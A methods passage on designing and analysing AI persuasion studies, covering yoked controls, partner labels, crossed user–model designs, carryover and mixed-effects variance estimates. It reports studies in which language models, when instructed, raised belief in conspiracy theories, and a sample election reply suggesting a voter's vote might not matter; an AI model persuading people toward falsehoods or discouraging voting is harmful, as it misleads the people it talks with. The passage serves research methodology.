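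A yoked control is a stricter way to isolate the effect of the exchange. The name comes from learning experiments in which one animal's actions determine what happens to both itself and a partner. In a chatbot study, one randomly chosen user has a live conversation and another reads the transcript. Both see the same words in the same order, so the set of texts is identical across the two groups. The readers' personalities can't have shaped the texts, because other people wrote the user's half.

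Giving yoked readers a transcript of someone else's conversation also makes the text less relevant to them. If Ana tells the model that she worries about small businesses, its reply addresses that worry. Ben, who is yoked to Ana, worries about prices but reads the reply about small businesses. Suppose the live users move 9 points and their yoked readers 5. The 4-point gap combines the effect of taking part with the effect of getting answers to one's own concerns. The researcher could add a group who read transcripts from people with the same initial rating and the same main reason for it. If these readers move 7 points, better relevance accounts for at least 2 of the 4 points. The other 2 may come from taking part, or from differences in relevance that the matching missed.

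A transcript also shows Ben how Ana responds, and if she gives way, that might sway him more than the model's arguments do. Hiding her messages would remove this influence but could make the model's replies hard to follow.

As of December 2026, no study of AI persuasion appears to have used a yoked control. The fixed text in *Deflecting the Value Compass* comes closest, but it isn't a transcript of anyone's conversation.

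### Human persuaders and partner labels

Researchers often use people as the benchmark for AI, as the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Replacing an AI with a person changes several things at once. The human advisers that Maier and colleagues recruited wrote about 65 words per conversation, and the AI wrote 525. Users also asked the AI more factual and ethical questions and more often asked it outright for advice. Some of that difference in users' behavior may come from whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI, regardless of what the adviser writes.

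Labels can separate the two, because researchers can vary who writes the messages and what they tell users about the writer. Here are four invented average shifts:

| | Users think it's an AI | Users think it's a human |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes | 9 | 7 |
| Human writes | 8 | 6 |

In the usual experiment, users know whether they are talking to an AI or a human. The AI scores 9 points and the humans score 6, but only 1 point of that 3-point lead comes from what the AI writes, and the other 2 come from users knowing which they are talking to.

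*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that compare the two cells in the top row. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote every reply and tried to persuade them of the opposite of their initial view. Some participants thought they were talking with an AI, and others thought they were talking with another participant. Those who thought it was an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

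The proposed explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Later experiments tested the explanation by changing how much people wanted to argue, or were able to. Participants argued more when told that the AI was open to persuasion, and the AI label's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI label also lost its relative advantage when participants got a message they couldn't reply to. These tests are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion, which could mean that stubborn people argue more. Tomaino reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so it's unclear how much of a typical gap between AI and human persuaders they could explain.

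This effect comes from users' expectations, but it isn't a user effect in the sense of the equation, because it can affect all users equally. A researcher who compares a labelled AI with labelled humans will mistake it for the model's skill. That mistake matters a great deal for a claim that AI writes better arguments, but not for a company deciding whether to install an openly labelled chatbot, since its customers will have the same expectation.

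The experiments don't isolate the label perfectly, because instructing the model to present itself as a person or as an AI may also have changed how it wrote. Boissin and colleagues varied the label and the writing style separately. They told users that GPT-4o was either an AI or an expert, and they prompted it to write either normally or in a more human style. Neither change made a significant difference in a sample of 955. However, the word "expert" suggests knowledge as well as a human partner, and those could have opposite effects.

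Ballot and colleagues used the same prompt under both labels and found the reverse of Tomaino's result. Belief in a Covid-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when users thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. There was no clear difference in how much they argued back. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180. Such people may be harder to convince, and similar people in the AI-label group were not excluded. If the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would cut the gap from about 6 points to under 2. The gap would disappear if their belief in the conspiracy theory had risen by about 5 points. The human label probably did help, but perhaps by much less than 6 points.

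The topics may explain some of the disagreement, since a Covid-19 conspiracy theory is more serious than when to exercise. An AI advantage could also have causes other than the AI's arguments. Stanford (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That fits poorly with the advantage disappearing for one-way messages, although people can be receptive to a message without changing their minds. Expectations about a particular AI matter too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when researchers described it as partisan. Since the label's effect can be positive, negative or close to zero, researchers can't correct a comparison between AI and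 humans by subtracting a standard amount.

Leaving out the label doesn't remove users' expectations either, because they guess. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of the people who talked with an AI recognized it, but 53% of those who talked with a human also thought it was an AI, a difference of only 41 percentage points. Users may not believe even an honest label. Maier and colleagues promised that there would be no deception, yet only 64% of the people advised by a human believed it. The donation results were the same among those who did.

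Grouping users by whether they guessed they were talking to an AI reintroduces selection bias. FBK Magazine reports on an experiment in which people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. The researchers caution that the belief may have caused the agreement, or the agreement may have caused the belief.

Havin and Kleinman told everyone in advance whether their partner was a human or a bot, so their results for the two could be similar because the effects of the label and the messages cancelled out. Such announcements can also affect users before the conversation starts. In Walter's immigration experiment, people who expected to talk with a human already differed from the other groups in how they felt about their opponents and how willing they were to compromise, though not in their opinions on immigration. Subtracting ratings taken after the announcement would remove part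 of the effect of expecting a human. Researchers who want to measure that effect should collect the first ratings before they tell users whether their partner is a human or a bot.

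## Pairing users with models

With a suitable control, researchers can estimate how far a conversation moves people on average. It is harder to tell how much of one person's shift came from that person, because most experiments on AI persuasion give each user one conversation with one model. To separate the user effect from the rest, researchers need at least some users to talk with more than one model.

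Psychologists who study pairs of people had this problem long before chatbots. In 1984, Kenny and La Voie described the social relations model, which splits what happens in a pair into a part for each person and a part for the two together. Steele, Weltz and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data*, use an extended version to study who helps whom in a rural community in Nicaragua. Suppose that Rosa often helps Marta. Rosa may be helpful to everyone (an actor effect), Marta may get help from everyone (a partner effect), or the two may be close friends (a relationship effect). The model adds these up:

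**outcome = average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect + noise**

This is the equation from the first section with different labels. The actor is whichever party's behaviour the researcher records. In a persuasion study the actor is the user, because the researcher records whether the user's belief shifts, even though the model does the arguing. The actor effect is therefore the user effect, which is how persuadable the user is. The partner effect is the model effect, which is how persuasive the model is, and the relationship effect is the interaction effect.

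### Four ways to form pairs

Which influences a study can separate depends on who talks with whom. Suppose four people discuss politics in pairs. In the grids below, an x means that the researcher recorded how much the person in the row changed their political views after talking with the person in the column.

In a round-robin design, everybody talks with everybody else:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
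|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | | x | x | x |
| **Ben** | x | | x | x |
| **Cleo** | x | x | | x |
| **Dev** | x | x | x | |

Six conversations produce twelve shifts. The rows show who is easy to persuade and the columns show who is persuasive, after a small correction because nobody talks with themselves. Since everyone appears in both roles, the researcher can also estimate two kinds of reciprocity: whether persuadable people tend to be persuasive, and whether Ben moves Ana unusually far if Ana moves Ben unusually far.

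A block design divides people into two groups, and each person talks only with members of the other group:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | | | x | x |
| **Ben** | | | x | x |
| **Cleo** | x | x | | |
| **Dev** | x | x | | |

This suits groups with different roles, such as teachers and pupils. It supports the same estimates as a round robin, separately for each group. A half-block has the same conversations, but the researcher records the shifts of only one group:

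| | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | x | x |
| **Ben** | x | x |

The researcher can still separate how persuadable Ana and Ben are from how persuasive Cleo and Dev are. The researcher can't estimate reciprocity, because no one is measured both persuading and being persuaded.

In a one-with-many design, each persuader talks with several people, but each of those people talks with only one persuader:

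| | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | x | |
| **Ben** | x | |
| **Eve** | | x |
| **Finn** | | x |

If the pairing is random, the column averages give a fair comparison of Cleo and Dev. But each row has only one entry, so the user effect, the interaction effect and the noise cannot be separated. A one-with-many study with thousands of users could split the 12 points Ana had with model P in the first section into the average of 6, the model effect of 3, and a remaining 3 that might come from Ana's persuadability, a good match with P, or luck.

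Even a half-block doesn't separate the interaction effect from noise if each pair talks only once. Ana may have moved an extra point with P because P's style suits her, or because she was in a good mood that afternoon. A second conversation between Ana and P, on a different topic, would help distinguish these explanations.

Users and models have fixed roles, so the natural design for AI studies is a block with users in the rows and models in the columns. It is a half-block if the study measures only the users' beliefs. A complete one is rarely practical. Conversations in the 19-model experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted nine minutes on average, so a user would need almost three hours to talk with all 19. But the grid can have gaps, as long as users connect the models to one another:

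| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | x | x | |
| **Ben** | | x | x |
| **Cleo** | x | | x |

Two conversations per user are enough to compare three models, P, Q and R. Ana talks with P and Q, Ben with Q and R, and Cleo with P and R. Comparing the two models within each user removes that user's general persuadability from the result.

### What changes when the partner is a model

A human persuader gets tired, learns from earlier conversations and can only talk with so many people. A model can start afresh with each of thousands of users, and the researcher controls what information it has from earlier conversations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), for example, the researchers gave a new copy of GPT-4o the full transcript of the first conversation, and it corrected the false claims from that conversation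 in a second one.

One model can also act as several partners, because changing the system prompt can change its behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to get British adults to sign real petitions. Their second experiment combined four models with eight persuasion strategies, making 32 partners. Support for the petition rose by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations compared with the control group, depending on the strategy, while results were broadly similar across models. Averaging over the strategies gives a fair comparison of the models because each model used all eight. If only one model had used emotional appeals, its model effect would have included the effect of those appeals.

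Models from the same developer are often closely related. The 19-model experiments included 17 base models (models without extra training in persuasion) from only four families. There were nine versions of Qwen, four of GPT, three of Llama and one of Grok. Hackenburg and colleagues had also trained ten of the Qwen and Llama models on the same 100,000 conversations, which probably made them more alike. If a researcher wants to know about models in general, relatives add less information than strangers. For families of equal size:

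**effective number of models = number of models / (1 + (family size − 1) × correlation within families)**

With 16 models in four families of four and a correlation of 0.5 between models in the same family, the effective number of models is 16 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 6.4. Steele and colleagues faced a similar problem with people who live together, and gave each household its own actor and partner effects. A study could likewise give each model family its own effect, although four families are too few to estimate precisely how much families differ.

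The Nicaraguan study also shows a weakness in using belief ratings to measure persuadability. Both people in a pair reported on the help that passed between them, so the researchers could estimate how much some people overstate or understate it. But only Ana can report her beliefs. If she tends to use the extremes of the rating scale, her shifts will look large with every model, and the equation will overestimate her persuadability.

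Measuring a second kind of outcome can help, but it may rank the models differently. In the petition experiments, effects on support and effects on signatures had a correlation of 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalize poorly to behaviour. With only eight strategies, though, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the two effects could still be closely related. It is safest to limit claims about a model's effect to the outcome that the study measured.

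### Order and topic

When a user talks to one model after another, the earlier conversation can affect the later one. Researchers call this carryover. For example, someone who has just heard one model's case for a higher minimum wage brings those arguments, and perhaps a new opinion, to the conversation with the next model.

The conspiracy experiments show how much carryover can matter. In the second experiment, GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory with some users and lowered their belief by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. With other users it argued for the theory and raised their belief by 11.9 points. A correction chat then lowered these users' belief by 15.4 points if measured from the rating just before that chat, but by only 3.2 points if measured from the start. Neither figure matches the 12.9-point drop among users whom the same version of GPT-4o hadn't misled. Carryover isn't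 the only difference between the groups, because the misled users also read a notice before the correction saying that the AI might have used false information.

The effects of one conversation may carry over into the next even if users wait between them. In the 19-model experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. Changing the topic avoids repeating the same arguments, but it may not prevent carryover either. Costello and colleagues found that the conversations also changed users' belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. Users' trust in AI rose too, and those who trusted AI more at the start tended to change their beliefs more.

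Counterbalancing deals with the simpler kinds of carryover. The researcher varies the order of models and topics so that no model benefits from its position. With two models and two topics, four groups are enough:

| Group | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P on wages | Q on housing |
| 2 | Q on wages | P on housing |
| 3 | P on housing | Q on wages |
| 4 | Q on housing | P on wages |

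Suppose people move 2 points less in a second conversation because they are tired, and 3 points more on wages than on housing. If everyone were in group 1, order and topic alone would give P a 5-point advantage over Q. Across all four groups, each model comes second half the time and discusses wages half the time, so these effects cancel.

Carryover effects don't cancel if one model affects the next conversation more than the other does. Suppose P moves users 9 points and Q moves them 7 when each comes first, but users learn to ask for sources while talking to P, which reduces Q's effect by 4 points when Q comes second. Q then averages (7 + 3) / 2 = 5, and P appears to lead by 4 points instead of 2. Comparing only first conversations gives the correct answer, because no user has talked to the other model yet. A crossed study should therefore randomize the order and report the first conversations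 separately. If those results differ from the full results by more than chance would explain, carryover is a likely reason.

### Four studies by who met whom

Four recent projects show how far current designs are from a crossed design. Three are the 19-model, conspiracy and petition experiments. The fourth is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which AI systems argued for presidential candidates. The entry for that project covers its experiment on the 2024 US presidential election.

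| Study | How users got a model | Effects it can separate | What stays mixed | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | At random, along with an issue and usually a prompt | Model, prompt, issue | User, pairing and noise | Link the records of people who took part more than once |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Everyone got the same system; chance decided which candidate it supported | Candidate, policy or personality focus | The system with AI in general; user with chosen topic | Choose the model that writes the replies at random |
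| Costello and colleagues, experiments 1–3 | One version or prompt of GPT-4o per experiment | Arguing for or against | Version or prompt with sample and date | Randomize the versions within one sample |
| Costello and colleagues, experiment 4 | At random from four models | Model, arguing for or against | User with chosen conspiracy; two versions of Gemini | Choose the model that gives the correction at random |
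| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | At random, along with a petition and a prompt | Model, prompt, petition | User, pairing and noise | Link the records of people in both experiments |

The 19-model experiments made the fairest comparison of models, although people were not equally likely to be assigned to each one. In the first experiment, 6,686 people completed a political conversation with GPT-4o and 663 with the smallest Qwen model. The unequal group sizes affect only the precision of the estimates. Dropout is a greater threat because it can make the groups differ despite random assignment. About 11% of the people assigned to the smallest Qwen model left before the final ratings, compared with 2.4% for a Qwen model 64 times its size. If impatient people were the ones who left, the users who remained with the smallest model would differ from those who remained with the larger one.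 Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses on the assumption that people who left had not changed their views, and their main results held.

Their data already contain much of a crossed design. The three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. If nobody took part in the same experiment twice, each person gave at most three responses, so at least 17,310 people took part in more than one experiment. In the first experiment, most participants also had a second chat on a new issue. The researchers' main regressions adjust for each user's first rating but don't include user effects. Linking each person's responses would show, without recruiting anyone new, whether people whose ratings changed a lot with one model also changed a lot with another.

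Some of those links are better than others. The second chat in the first experiment was always with GPT-4o, so for most users the effect of switching models is mixed with the effect of chatting a second time. Users who had GPT-4o both times can help, because differences between their two chats can't come from switching models. Those differences could still come from the issues, since the first chat used a list of ten and the second a much longer one. People also chose whether to return for later experiments, and those who did may be unusually interested in politics or fond of chatbots.

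In the US election experiment, 2,306 people talked with a system of three AI agents. One decided whether to search the web, another ran the search, and the third wrote the replies. The researchers randomized whether the system supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, so the experiment can measure the effect of that choice. But every user talked with the same system, so the experiment can't measure how much the results depended on it. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked for "a thorough cross-LLM comparison" if the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about language models in general.

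Lin and colleagues also gave the system different instructions for people who already supported the candidate it was promoting and people who didn't. When it argued for Harris, her supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.4 points, while that of Trump supporters barely changed. This difference could reflect the voters or the instructions. One sample reply promoting Trump offered to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". Giving some people on both sides the same instructions would separate the two explanations.

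Choosing the third agent at random from several models would turn the experiment into a comparison of models. A second conversation with a different model would make it a crossed design. About 84% of the users completed a follow-up survey more than a month later, and they could have had this conversation after giving their final ratings, without affecting the original results.

In the fourth conspiracy experiment, 1,272 Americans talked with one of four models, which argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the user had chosen. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points because it usually argued against the theory. The model effect thus includes whether a model follows its instructions. It helps predict what would happen if someone misused these models, but it doesn't show how persuasive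 GPT-5.2 would be if it complied. Analyzing only the conversations in which it complied would bring back selection bias, since whether it complied may have depended on what the user had written.

Letting users choose the theory also makes it hard to identify persuadable people. Across all four experiments, the gap between the average shifts when a model argued for and against a theory was about 39 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job and 18 points for the alleged cover-up at Area 51. A user who moved a long way may have been easy to persuade or may have picked a belief that was easy to change. Having each user discuss two theories would help distinguish these explanations.

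Everyone in the fourth experiment also had a correction chat, always with GPT-4o. Choosing that model at random would give each user a second partner with almost no extra work, provided that all the candidates could reliably correct false claims. The comparison between correctors would be fair, but the user effect would be harder to interpret, because the second chat was meant to undo the effects of some first chats and reinforce those of others. The Gemini results should also be split by date, which requires no new data, because Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study.

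The petition experiments assigned everything important at random, and some users returned. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so 3,171 people took part in both if nobody took part twice in one. Their records could show whether the same people respond to different models six months apart. Signatures are less suitable for this than ratings, because someone who signed a petition in September can't be persuaded to sign it again in March, and six of the eight petitions appeared in both experiments. A crossed study of behaviour needs a new petition for each conversation.

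### Comparing models across studies

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, is not a substitute for a crossed design, because studies that use different models can also differ in other ways. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, at 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied between studies, and the model, the design of the conversation and the subject area together explained 82% of that variance. This combined figure does not show how much of the variance was due to the model alone.

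The 82% describes differences between the average results of studies. It is not a variance component in the sense of the equation above, and it doesn't measure how much users differ from one another. It also doesn't show that the choice of model caused the differences. Users were not randomly assigned to studies, and a study with a newer model may also have different participants, topics and controls. Hölbling and colleagues caution that the figure rests on a small number of studies. When a few studies differ in several ways, a statistical model can explain most of the variance without identifying which difference mattered.

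Even experiments by the same team can be hard to compare. AI conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first petition experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which had newer models and new strategies designed to prompt action. Both experiments also included the same prompt telling the model to use facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. The new strategies can't explain that rise, which may come from the models, the two new petitions, the participants or the six months between the experiments. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were used in both, so comparing their results under this prompt would show whether the effect rose even when the model stayed the same.

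The conspiracy experiments allow a similar check. GPT-4o's effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points in the second experiment to 4.6 in the third, where it was told to use only accurate arguments. The two experiments used separate samples, with average ages of 59 and 48. If the new participants had been harder to persuade, arguments against the theories should also have lost much of their effect, but they hardly did, with effects of 12.9 points in one experiment and 11.0 in the other. The instruction is therefore the more likely cause, though randomizing it within one sample would have settled the question.

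Both checks rely on something that stayed the same between experiments. Researchers can plan for this by including a common model, or anchor, in every study. These are invented average shifts:

| | Anchor model | Tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Study A: students discussing tax | 4 | P: 6 |
| Study B: retirees discussing vaccines | 7 | Q: 9 |

Q appears to beat P by 3 points, but each is 2 points ahead of the anchor model in its own study. The 3-point gap therefore comes from differences between the studies, assuming the anchor's lead or deficit against another model would be the same among students discussing tax as among retirees discussing vaccines.

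Human persuaders, the anchor in comparisons between AI and people, are a poor choice because their persuasiveness varies. In the debate experiments described earlier, the most effective class of human persuaders moved users about twice as far as the least effective. A model that ties with champion debaters is much more persuasive than one that ties with random online workers, but both results would enter a meta-analysis as a difference of zero. An open-weight model is a better anchor because researchers can keep their own copy, which no company can update or withdraw between studies.

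## Estimating how much comes from users, models and pairings

In the data from a crossed study, each row describes one conversation: who the user was, which model they talked with and how far they moved. Researchers can split the variation in those shifts with a mixed-effects regression, which contains both fixed and random effects. For conversation k between user i and model j:

**shift(i, j, k) = μ + u(i) + m(j) + p(i, j) + e(i, j, k)**

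This is the equation from the first section, with μ for the grand mean, u for the user effect, m for the model effect, p for the interaction effect and e for the noise. All the terms except μ are random. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the formula is:

`shift ~ 1 + (1 | user) + (1 | model) + (1 | user:model)`

The first 1 stands for the grand mean, and each bracket adds a random intercept for every user, model or pairing. The package adds the noise term automatically. If the topic and the order of conversations vary, the researcher can add `+ topic + position` as fixed effects.

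### What repeated conversations reveal

Suppose these are the true variances, in squared points:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 7.7 | 15% |
| Models | 4 | 2.0 | 1% |
| Pairings | 16 | 4.0 | 4% |
| Noise | 320 | 17.9 | 80% |

If every user has one conversation, the shifts of the people who talked with model P have a variance of 60 + 16 + 320 = 396. The model's own variance doesn't appear because all of them used P. The researcher sees only the total, which could also be 396 if users didn't differ at all and all the variance were noise. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from users, pairings or noise.

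A second conversation with a different model begins to split it. Ana's shift with P and her shift with Q share only her user effect. The researcher measures this shared part with a covariance, multiplying how far each user was above or below the average for P by how far they were above or below the average for Q, then averaging the products over all users. The covariance will be 60, the user variance. The correlation between the two shifts is only 60 / 396 = 0.15, so a scatter plot would show little visible pattern even though some users are much easier to persuade than others.

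If Ana talks with P twice, on different topics, the two shifts share both her user effect and her interaction effect with P. Their covariance, 76, is therefore the user variance plus the pairing variance. Since the user variance is 60, the pairing variance is 76 − 60 = 16. The noise variance is 396 − 76 = 320.

These estimates need a lot of people. With 1,000 users who each talk with two models, the estimate of 60 has a standard error of about 13, so it would typically miss the true value by about that much. If another 1,000 users each talk with one model twice, the difference of 16 between the two covariances has a standard error of about 18, so a study of these 2,000 people could easily find no pairing variance. Reducing that standard error to 8 would take about 5,000 people in each group, so a smaller study that finds no sign of good or bad matches between users and models is weak evidence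 that there are none.

If no pair is repeated, the researcher has to drop the last bracket from the formula. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, has only one result for each combination of model, benchmark and language, and it leaves out the three-way interaction because including it "would simply re-label noise". In a persuasion study with one conversation per pair, the 16 and the 320 likewise merge into a residual of 336.

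The calculation also assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), a guide to designs of this kind, states this as the assumption that the noise in different observations is independent, with no carryover. The assumption can fail if users rate the same statement before the first chat, between the two chats and after the second. If Ana's middle rating happens to be too high, her first shift will be too large and her second too small by the same amount. If such errors have a variance of 50, the covariance falls from 60 to 10, and users will seem almost equally persuadable. Using a new topic for the second chat, with its own first rating, avoids this.

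Carryover can also increase the covariance. A user who happens to have a convincing first conversation may trust AI more and move further in the second, and in the regression the similarity will look like an effect of the user's character. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), each participant had four conversations with a chatbot, and one analysis adjusted for each conversation's position in the sequence. This removes a general trend across conversations, but not effects that depend on how a particular person's earlier conversation went.

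### When to treat the models as random

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark warned researchers about what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. They would compare two kinds of words, using a small set of each, and test statistically whether the result would hold for new people. They didn't test whether it would hold for new words, though they usually drew conclusions about words in general. A difference caused by a few unusual words could therefore be mistaken for a general difference between the two kinds.

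Judd and colleagues find the same mistake in studies of faces and of psychotherapy. Researchers who ignore the differences between therapists when testing a new therapy can mistake the effect of a few gifted therapists for that of a better treatment. Their earlier article, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), attributes the mistake partly to traditional analysis of variance, which makes it hard to treat both people and stimuli as random. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in simulations that tests that treat only one of the two as random can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

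AI models can play the part of the therapists. Suppose a researcher compares four open-weight models with four proprietary ones, using the variances above and 500 users per model, each with one conversation. The two types are in fact equally persuasive on average. An analysis that ignores the differences between individual models gives the comparison a standard error of about 0.63 points. But the four models of one type may happen to be better than the four of the other, and once this is included the standard error is:

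**√(4/4 + 4/4 + 396/2,000 + 396/2,000) ≈ 1.55**

The researcher would report a significant difference between the types about 42% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even with unlimited users, the standard error would never fall below √2, or about 1.41, because there would still be only four models of each type.

The smaller standard error is correct when the claim covers only the models tested. For example, a study to help a school find out which of four named chatbots moves pupils' opinions least should treat the models as fixed effects. In lme4, the researcher does this by replacing the bracketed model term with `+ model`. If the claim is about "AI" or "open-weight models", the models tested are a sample from a wider population and should be treated as random effects.

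A random intercept for models only lets some models have higher outcomes than others overall. A researcher who tests a prompt on several models wants to know how much the prompt's effect differs between them, so the formula needs `(1 + prompt | model)`, which gives each model its own prompt effect.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how conversation memory affects six language models. Its main analysis treats the models as fixed. One of the main findings, that memory makes a certain kind of error much rarer, remains clear in a second analysis that gives the models a random intercept instead. But this analysis still assumes that memory has the same effect in every model, so it provides little evidence about whether a seventh model would behave the same way.

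Random effects also assume that the models are independent draws from a population. Models from the same developer often aren't independent, and models from different developers may not be either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. In the paper's own tests of 38 models, pairs whose open-ended answers were more similar in structure tended to share more wrong answers.

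Models that give the same wrong answers on a test may still differ in how persuasive they are. But if similar training has led today's models to argue in similar ways, the variation among them will understate how different a new kind of model could be. A researcher who can include only a few models would do better to choose dissimilar ones, and a measure like Tieman and Markou's could help identify them.

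### More users or more models

If the models are a sample, researchers have two sample sizes to decide on. Suppose every user talks once with every model, and the researcher wants the average shift for users and models in general. The average of all the shifts differs from the true grand mean because of the particular users, models, pairings and moments in the study. Averaging over 500 users divides the user variance by 500, and averaging over four models divides the model variance by four. Each pairing and each piece of noise occurs only once, so the number of conversations divides those. Because the four sources are independent, their contributions add up:

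**variance of the mean = 60 / users + 4 / models + (16 + 320) / conversations**

The standard error is the square root of this sum:

| Users × models | Conversations | From users | From models | From pairings and noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 4 | 2,000 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| 250 × 8 | 2,000 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 × 4 | 4,000 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.07 |

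Models account for only 1% of the variance between conversations, but for 78% of the uncertainty about the mean in the first row. Doubling the number of users barely reduces that uncertainty, while doubling the number of models and halving the number of users reduces it considerably with the same number of conversations.

The standard errors understate the advantage of using eight models instead of four. Four models give a poor estimate of how much models vary, so the 95% interval has to be wider to allow for that. It extends roughly 3.3 points either side of the mean with four models and 2.1 with eight.

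Because few people would sit through eight conversations, a study can instead have 1,000 users each talk with two of the eight models, in balanced combinations. The study still has 2,000 conversations, and the standard error falls to 0.85. If the claim concerns only the four models in the first row, the term for models drops out of the calculation and the standard error is 0.54. These standard errors are for the average shift. Estimating a causal effect also requires subtracting the shift in a control group, which adds that group's sampling error.

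Crossing makes the comparison of P with Q only slightly more precise. If 500 people talk with both, the difference has a standard error of √(2 × 336 / 500) = 1.16. If 500 people talk with P and another 500 with Q, it is √(2 × 396 / 500) = 1.26. Crossing removes the user variance from the comparison, but most of the variance here is noise, which remains. The crossed study also needs only half as many people and, more importantly, it allows the user variance to be estimated, which the other design does not.

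Judd and colleagues describe a similar ceiling for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They consider a design in which each stimulus, such as a photograph of a face, appears in only one of the two conditions. Suppose differences between the stimuli account for 30% of the variance and the true effect is half a standard deviation. Their formula implies that a study with eight stimuli has at most about a 20% chance of detecting the effect, however many people take part. With 32 stimuli, the ceiling rises to about 70%.

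Researchers can also raise power by choosing very similar stimuli, but the results then apply only to stimuli like those. Using only the newest and largest chatbots in a persuasion study likewise raises power, but limits the results to similar chatbots.

### How little a few models reveal

Estimating the average persuasiveness of models is easier than estimating how much they differ. Kishore (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, which is a method for working out how well a score would generalize to other raters, instructions or occasions. In the example, three language models rate 120 written requests by people learning English, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model rates each request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

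Some models rate more generously than others, and the tutorial estimates the variance of these differences at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. In standard deviations, the interval is 0.14 to 2.0 points, so the models might be almost equally generous or might differ by nearly half the scale. The interval is this wide because there are only three models, even though the ratings determine each model's average quite precisely. The variance from pairings between requests and models has a much narrower interval, from 0.126 to 0.191, because there are 360 pairs.

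Persuasion studies have the same problem. Suppose a researcher somehow knew the exact persuasiveness of each model and estimated the model variance at 4. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, these would be the 95% intervals:

| Models in the study | 95% interval for the model variance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 to 56 |
| 8 | 1.7 to 17 |
| 20 | 2.3 to 8.5 |

When a study has few models, Kishore advises researchers to report the interval, consider Bayesian estimation, or treat the models as fixed and limit their claims to those models. Bayesian estimation combines the data with prior knowledge. It could use earlier studies to rule out the upper end of the first interval, where models would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, but the result would then depend partly on those studies.

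Kishore also calculates what share of the variation in average scores reflects real differences between the requests. The share is 0.74 with one rating per request. It rises only to 0.78 with five ratings by the same model using the same wording, but to 0.88 with four ratings spread over two models and two wordings. Repeating a rating averages out chance variation between runs, but not one model's tendency to score certain requests higher.

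The same calculation shows how well a persuasion study could identify persuadable users. With the invented variances, the share of the variation in users' average shifts that reflects real differences between users is:

**60 / (60 + 16 / models per user + 320 / conversations per user)**

A user's score has a reliability of only 0.15 after one conversation, so a researcher who labels people "persuadable" at that point is mostly labelling noise. Reliability rises to 0.38 after four conversations with the same model and 0.42 after four with different models. Reaching 0.78 takes about 20 conversations, each with a different model.

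Models are much easier to rank than users, although they vary far less. If the same 500 users talk with every model, each model's average is taken over 500 pairings, each with its own noise, and the share is 4 / (4 + 336 / 500) = 0.86. Researchers can therefore identify the more persuasive models quite reliably, but they learn almost nothing about which users are easy to persuade.

### AI against expert persuaders

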